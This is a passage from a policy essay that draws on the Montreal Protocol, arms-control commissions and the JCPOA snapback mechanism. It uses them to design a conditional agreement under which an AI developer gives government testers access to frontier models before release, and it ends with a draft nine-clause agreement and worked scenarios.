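Any lasting commitment needs corrections, but a party that accepts them may fear that new duties will arrive under the same label. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* has separate procedures for the two. It began with a freeze on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, at 1986 levels, followed by cuts. For deeper or faster cuts in substances already on its lists, the parties use the adjustment procedure in UNEP's *Article 2*, the official text from the UN Environment Programme:

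1. The parties start from expert assessments of the science, the technology and the costs.
2. The secretariat circulates a proposed cut at least six months before the meeting.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the cut, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The cut binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after official notice.

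Putting a new substance under control takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A single meeting in 1997 adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments needed only the six months' notice, according to the United Nations notification, while the amendment needed 20 ratifications to take effect.

Adjustment has been much faster than amendment. The Montreal Protocol's original schedule would have halved CFC consumption from 1998. After adjustments in 1990 and 1992, developed countries had to stop almost all of it by 1996. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases. Ten years later, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports, and the other 22 were not bound by it to cut HFCs.

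A country that loses the vote on an adjustment has to accept a cut it opposed, but it agreed to the voting rule when it joined, so the tightening is not unilateral. The rule determines which countries are protected from cuts they oppose. An earlier version, also published by UNEP, required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled substances, which favoured the heaviest users.

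Adjustments can be large, however. Going from a 50 per cent cut to a ban costs a country more than adding an obscure chemical would. If a developer accepted the same procedure, other parties could outvote it and impose a 60-day wait, because the agreement already sets a number of days. The developer would therefore need a ceiling on adjustments. A right to delay release would be like a new substance and would need the developer's fresh consent.

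### Paying for each added term

A party has less to lose by leaving when its terms get worse, but a payment tied to its compliance can make up for the worse terms. Under Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, developing countries' ability to make the required cuts in ozone-depleting substances depends on money and technology from richer countries. If too little arrives, a developing country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the secretariat that it cannot comply. The other parties cannot start non-compliance procedures against it until their next meeting has considered the case.

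This clause may soon matter. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. Their technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica, so the package covers 41 to 57 per cent of it. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) notes that the previous three-year fund was a record $965 million.

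Paying a party to keep an interim commitment can fail if the payment is too small or if the payer cannot deliver it alone. The Europeans' offer to Iran in February 2004, for example, depended on other governments' votes. Payment can also reward the wrong conduct. Under one climate scheme, factories earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, and some appear to have produced more of it in order to destroy more. Similarly, if a government paid a developer for every extra day of testing, the developer would have a reason to cooperate slowly with the testers. A fixed payment per model would avoid this.

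### End dates, renewal and escape

An end date reassures a party that cannot predict how circumstances will change. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos treats it as insurance in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*. Her model predicts that states will limit an agreement's duration more often when they are more uncertain about its benefits and more averse to risk, and less often when a limit has greater drawbacks. A random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security fits these predictions.

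In the larger dataset she later assembled, more than half of the agreements have a planned end, and parties often follow one with another. An agreement that is no longer in force may therefore have done what the parties intended. Seventy per cent of the agreements allow withdrawal, but only 19 per cent have an escape clause, which lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving.

The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, before its successor was ready. Both governments announced that they would keep to its limits while they negotiated, and this worked because both wanted it to. When New START expired in 2026, Russia offered to do the same, but the United States did not take up the offer. A short automatic extension would at least keep the terms in force while the parties are still negotiating.

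If leaving is easy, parties may be more likely to leave, and they can threaten to do so whenever they want better terms. But a cautious party might never join without a way out, and Helfer, a legal scholar, describes withdrawal clauses as pervasive. Koremenos's data show which clauses states choose, but not that the same agreements would have collapsed without them, because states that expect trouble may be the ones that insist on an exit. Exit clauses are safest when a party that leaves gives up something valuable, such as the market access that probably kept countries in the GATT.

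Escape clauses need to carry a penalty, because governments would otherwise use them whenever a promise became inconvenient. In trade agreements, for example, a country that temporarily raises tariffs to protect an industry often has to compensate its partners or accept retaliation.

### A standing body for disputed meanings

In 2004 Iran and the IAEA disagreed about whether Iran's suspension covered uranium conversion, and they had no joint body that could settle the matter. The United States and the Soviet Union had created one in December 1972, when their *Memorandum of Understanding* set up the Standing Consultative Commission to help carry out the Interim Agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on missile defences and a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*, both sides had wanted a permanent body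 for questions about compliance.

The American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, urged President Nixon to appoint the commission's members quickly. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, he argued that the commission could recognise problems early and help negotiators avoid them in later agreements. One such problem was the shelters that the United States had put over missile silos. The Soviet Union complained that they blocked its satellites' view, and the Americans made them smaller.

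The commission had no judge, so it could settle only what both governments were willing to settle, such as the meaning of a vague term. From 1983 the United States complained about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. In 1985 the commissioners signed two "common understandings", one of which concerned the same treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. They did not resolve the radar dispute. The commission had no power to make the Soviet government admit the violation, and the admission came only in 1989. An independent chair with the power to decide would help resolve disputes over breaches, if the parties could agree on one.

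### Graded responses to a breach

If the only answer to a breach is to end the agreement, the injured party has to overlook small violations or overreact to them. Members of the Montreal Protocol can instead offer a country help, caution it or suspend particular rights. In 1995 Russia warned that it would miss the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. The other members restricted its exports, and donors paid to close its CFC factories. Russia stayed in the treaty and stopped production by the end of 2000, several years late.

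Koremenos (2011) contrasts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no punishment provisions, with the International Coffee Agreements of the 1960s, which set theirs out in great detail. She argues that states can omit penalties deliberately and may punish violations informally. The White House accord's lack of penalties therefore does not mean that a company could break it safely, although a company cannot plan for a punishment that is not written down.

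People can come to see a mild penalty as a fair exchange for breaking a rule, as parents may have done when day-care centers in Haifa fined them for late pickups. A developer might gladly accept a caution if it could launch two weeks before a competitor. Penalties therefore have to become serious before the offender benefits from the violation.

### Snapback

Penalties are ineffective if the offender has an ally who can block them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the JCPOA, lifted UN sanctions, and Russia or China could have vetoed any later attempt to restore them. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* avoided this by making the sanctions return by default. Any participant in the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. A single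 permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution.

The resolution also limited the power to restore sanctions. Sanctions relief would continue if the complaining state reported within the 30 days that the parties had resolved the problem. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that had been lawful. The power would end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the JCPOA's adoption.

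The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the JCPOA. It argued that it still had the right because the resolution listed it by name as a participant. Most Security Council members disagreed, and the attempt failed. A trigger clause should state whether a party that leaves the agreement keeps the right to use it.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, according to *Iran* (2025), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). They offered to extend the resolution's deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* specifies that the negotiations would be with the United States. Iran already had obligations to the inspectors, but the JCPOA did not require it to hold such talks.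 The Europeans were partly enforcing existing terms and partly asking for a new one in exchange for more time.

On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections, but the Europeans considered it insufficient. Ten days later the resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favour and nine against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It needed nine in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. On 26 September the Council rejected Russia and China's proposal for a six-month extension by the same margin. In the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the French delegate complained that Iran had not been open about the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. The sanctions returned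 on 27 September.

Iran had declared in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its side of the deal. After snapback, it moved to suspend the Cairo agreement. The penalty thus helped to end the arrangement it was supposed to protect, although little of it was left. The United States had withdrawn in 2018, Iran had been exceeding the limits since 2019, and Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, reports that Britain said in September 2026 that inspectors had had no access to Iran's nuclear sites since June 2025. By that account, inspectors lost access before the sanctions returned.

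The expiry date also gave the Europeans less reason to wait and see whether the Cairo agreement worked, because they would lose snapback if they did not use it before 18 October.

The automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran did not ensure their enforcement, either. Russia and China deny that snapback took place, while Britain insists that the sanctions bind every UN member. In March 2026 Russia and China objected even to a Council meeting on the subject, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Six months later they vetoed a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, and the committee overseeing the sanctions still had no chair, The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports. The mechanism's designers had removed the veto over restoring the sanctions but not over renewing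 the experts who would monitor them.

### Conditional commitments by AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic already attach conditions to their pledges, but these conditions let them do less when a rival is careless or close behind, and each company judges for itself whether its condition applies. Outside evaluators, like those Amodei wants inside every frontier company, could check the facts before a company relaxes its pledge. A fixed minimum would stop careless companies from setting the standard for everyone else.

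A condition can also make it easier to promise more. The Montreal Protocol took effect only once at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it, so no country had to make cuts alone. AI developers could likewise promise longer testing that takes effect only once companies holding most of the computing power used for frontier models have made the same promise. But there are so few companies at the frontier that one or two could prevent the promise from ever taking effect.

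*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty between states. Models that took more than a set amount of computing power to train would need strict oversight, and a network of government safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty is meant to adapt as research advances, so it would have to specify whether lowering the computing threshold counts as an adjustment. Lowering it would change only a number, but would bring oversight to developers who previously had none.

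### The 30-day promise, redrafted

The developer and the government could combine these devices in a short agreement:

1. The developer gives the government's testers each new frontier model at least 30 days before public release. The government may not use this agreement to delay release, except under clause 5.
2. The government warns the developer of any attempt to steal its models within two days of learning of it. It gives such warnings only to developers that provide equal access, whether or not they have signed.
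3. A panel has two members from each side and a chair whom they choose together. The chair settles disputes about meaning within ten days. Four of the five members can change the testing methods or set the wait at anything from 20 to 40 days. Changes apply after 60 days, and only to models not yet delivered.
4. Any other new duty needs both sides' signatures and must state what the other side gives in return. Refusing one is not a breach.
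5. If testers present written evidence of a new and serious danger, the chair decides within 48 hours whether the developer must postpone the release by up to 14 days. If the model is already public, the chair can order the developer to restrict the dangerous function for the same period. This can happen once per model.
6. A party that breaks a clause has ten days after written notice to correct the breach. The other side may then suspend its own matching duty. It may end the agreement at once only after the chair has confirmed three breaches in a year.
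7. If a competitor launches a comparable model without testing, the developer may shorten the wait for its own competing model to 15 days. The chair must first confirm the facts, within five days, and the developer must announce the change.
8. The agreement lasts a year, and both sides must sign to renew it. If they are still negotiating when it ends, the terms continue for 90 days. Either side may leave on 90 days' notice but must complete any test already under way.
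9. A new law replaces the clauses that cover the same subject. The others remain in force.

| Event | What the draft permits | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find a new danger | A delay, or a restriction on one function, of up to 14 days | The chair | Within 48 hours |
| A new government wants a 60-day wait | At most 40 days without a new clause | Four of the five panel members | 60 days after the vote |
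| It also wants to delay any release | A new clause, with something in return | Both sides | No deadline |
| It wants to leave | Withdrawal | The government alone | 90 days |
| A rival refuses to join and launches untested | A 15-day wait for the competing model | The chair, at the developer's request | Within five days |

Suppose testers find on day 26 that a model can plan attacks on water systems. The chair rules by day 28, and the launch moves from day 30 to day 44 at the latest. After that, officials need either the developer's agreement or a statute. If the model is already public, officials may find 48 hours too long to wait for a ruling. In June 2026, by Anthropic's account, they wanted Fable 5 withdrawn within 90 minutes. The draft leaves export controls and all other legal powers in place, so officials could still act at once. They don't have to use the draft's procedure, but it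 is quicker than a long dispute.

The new government cannot obtain 60 days from the panel, because the ceiling is 40. Even 40 would need the vote of at least one member the developer appointed. The government can offer something in exchange for the longer wait, give notice or ask parliament for a law. If parliament passes one, the developer would probably get no compensation, because the draft lacks the kind of promise that decided *Winstar*.

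The rival is the hardest case. The draft keeps the developer from falling far behind and still leaves testers 15 days, but if several companies stay out, 15 days could become normal. Withholding warnings may not matter much to a rival with a strong security team. The Montreal Protocol's members had a stronger tool in Article 4, which bans trade in controlled substances with countries outside the treaty. They can exempt an outsider only if it has submitted data showing that it fully complies with the controls and a meeting finds that it does. One ministry and one developer cannot impose a comparable penalty on a competitor, so if the rival refuses even equal access without a signature, only a law could make it wait.
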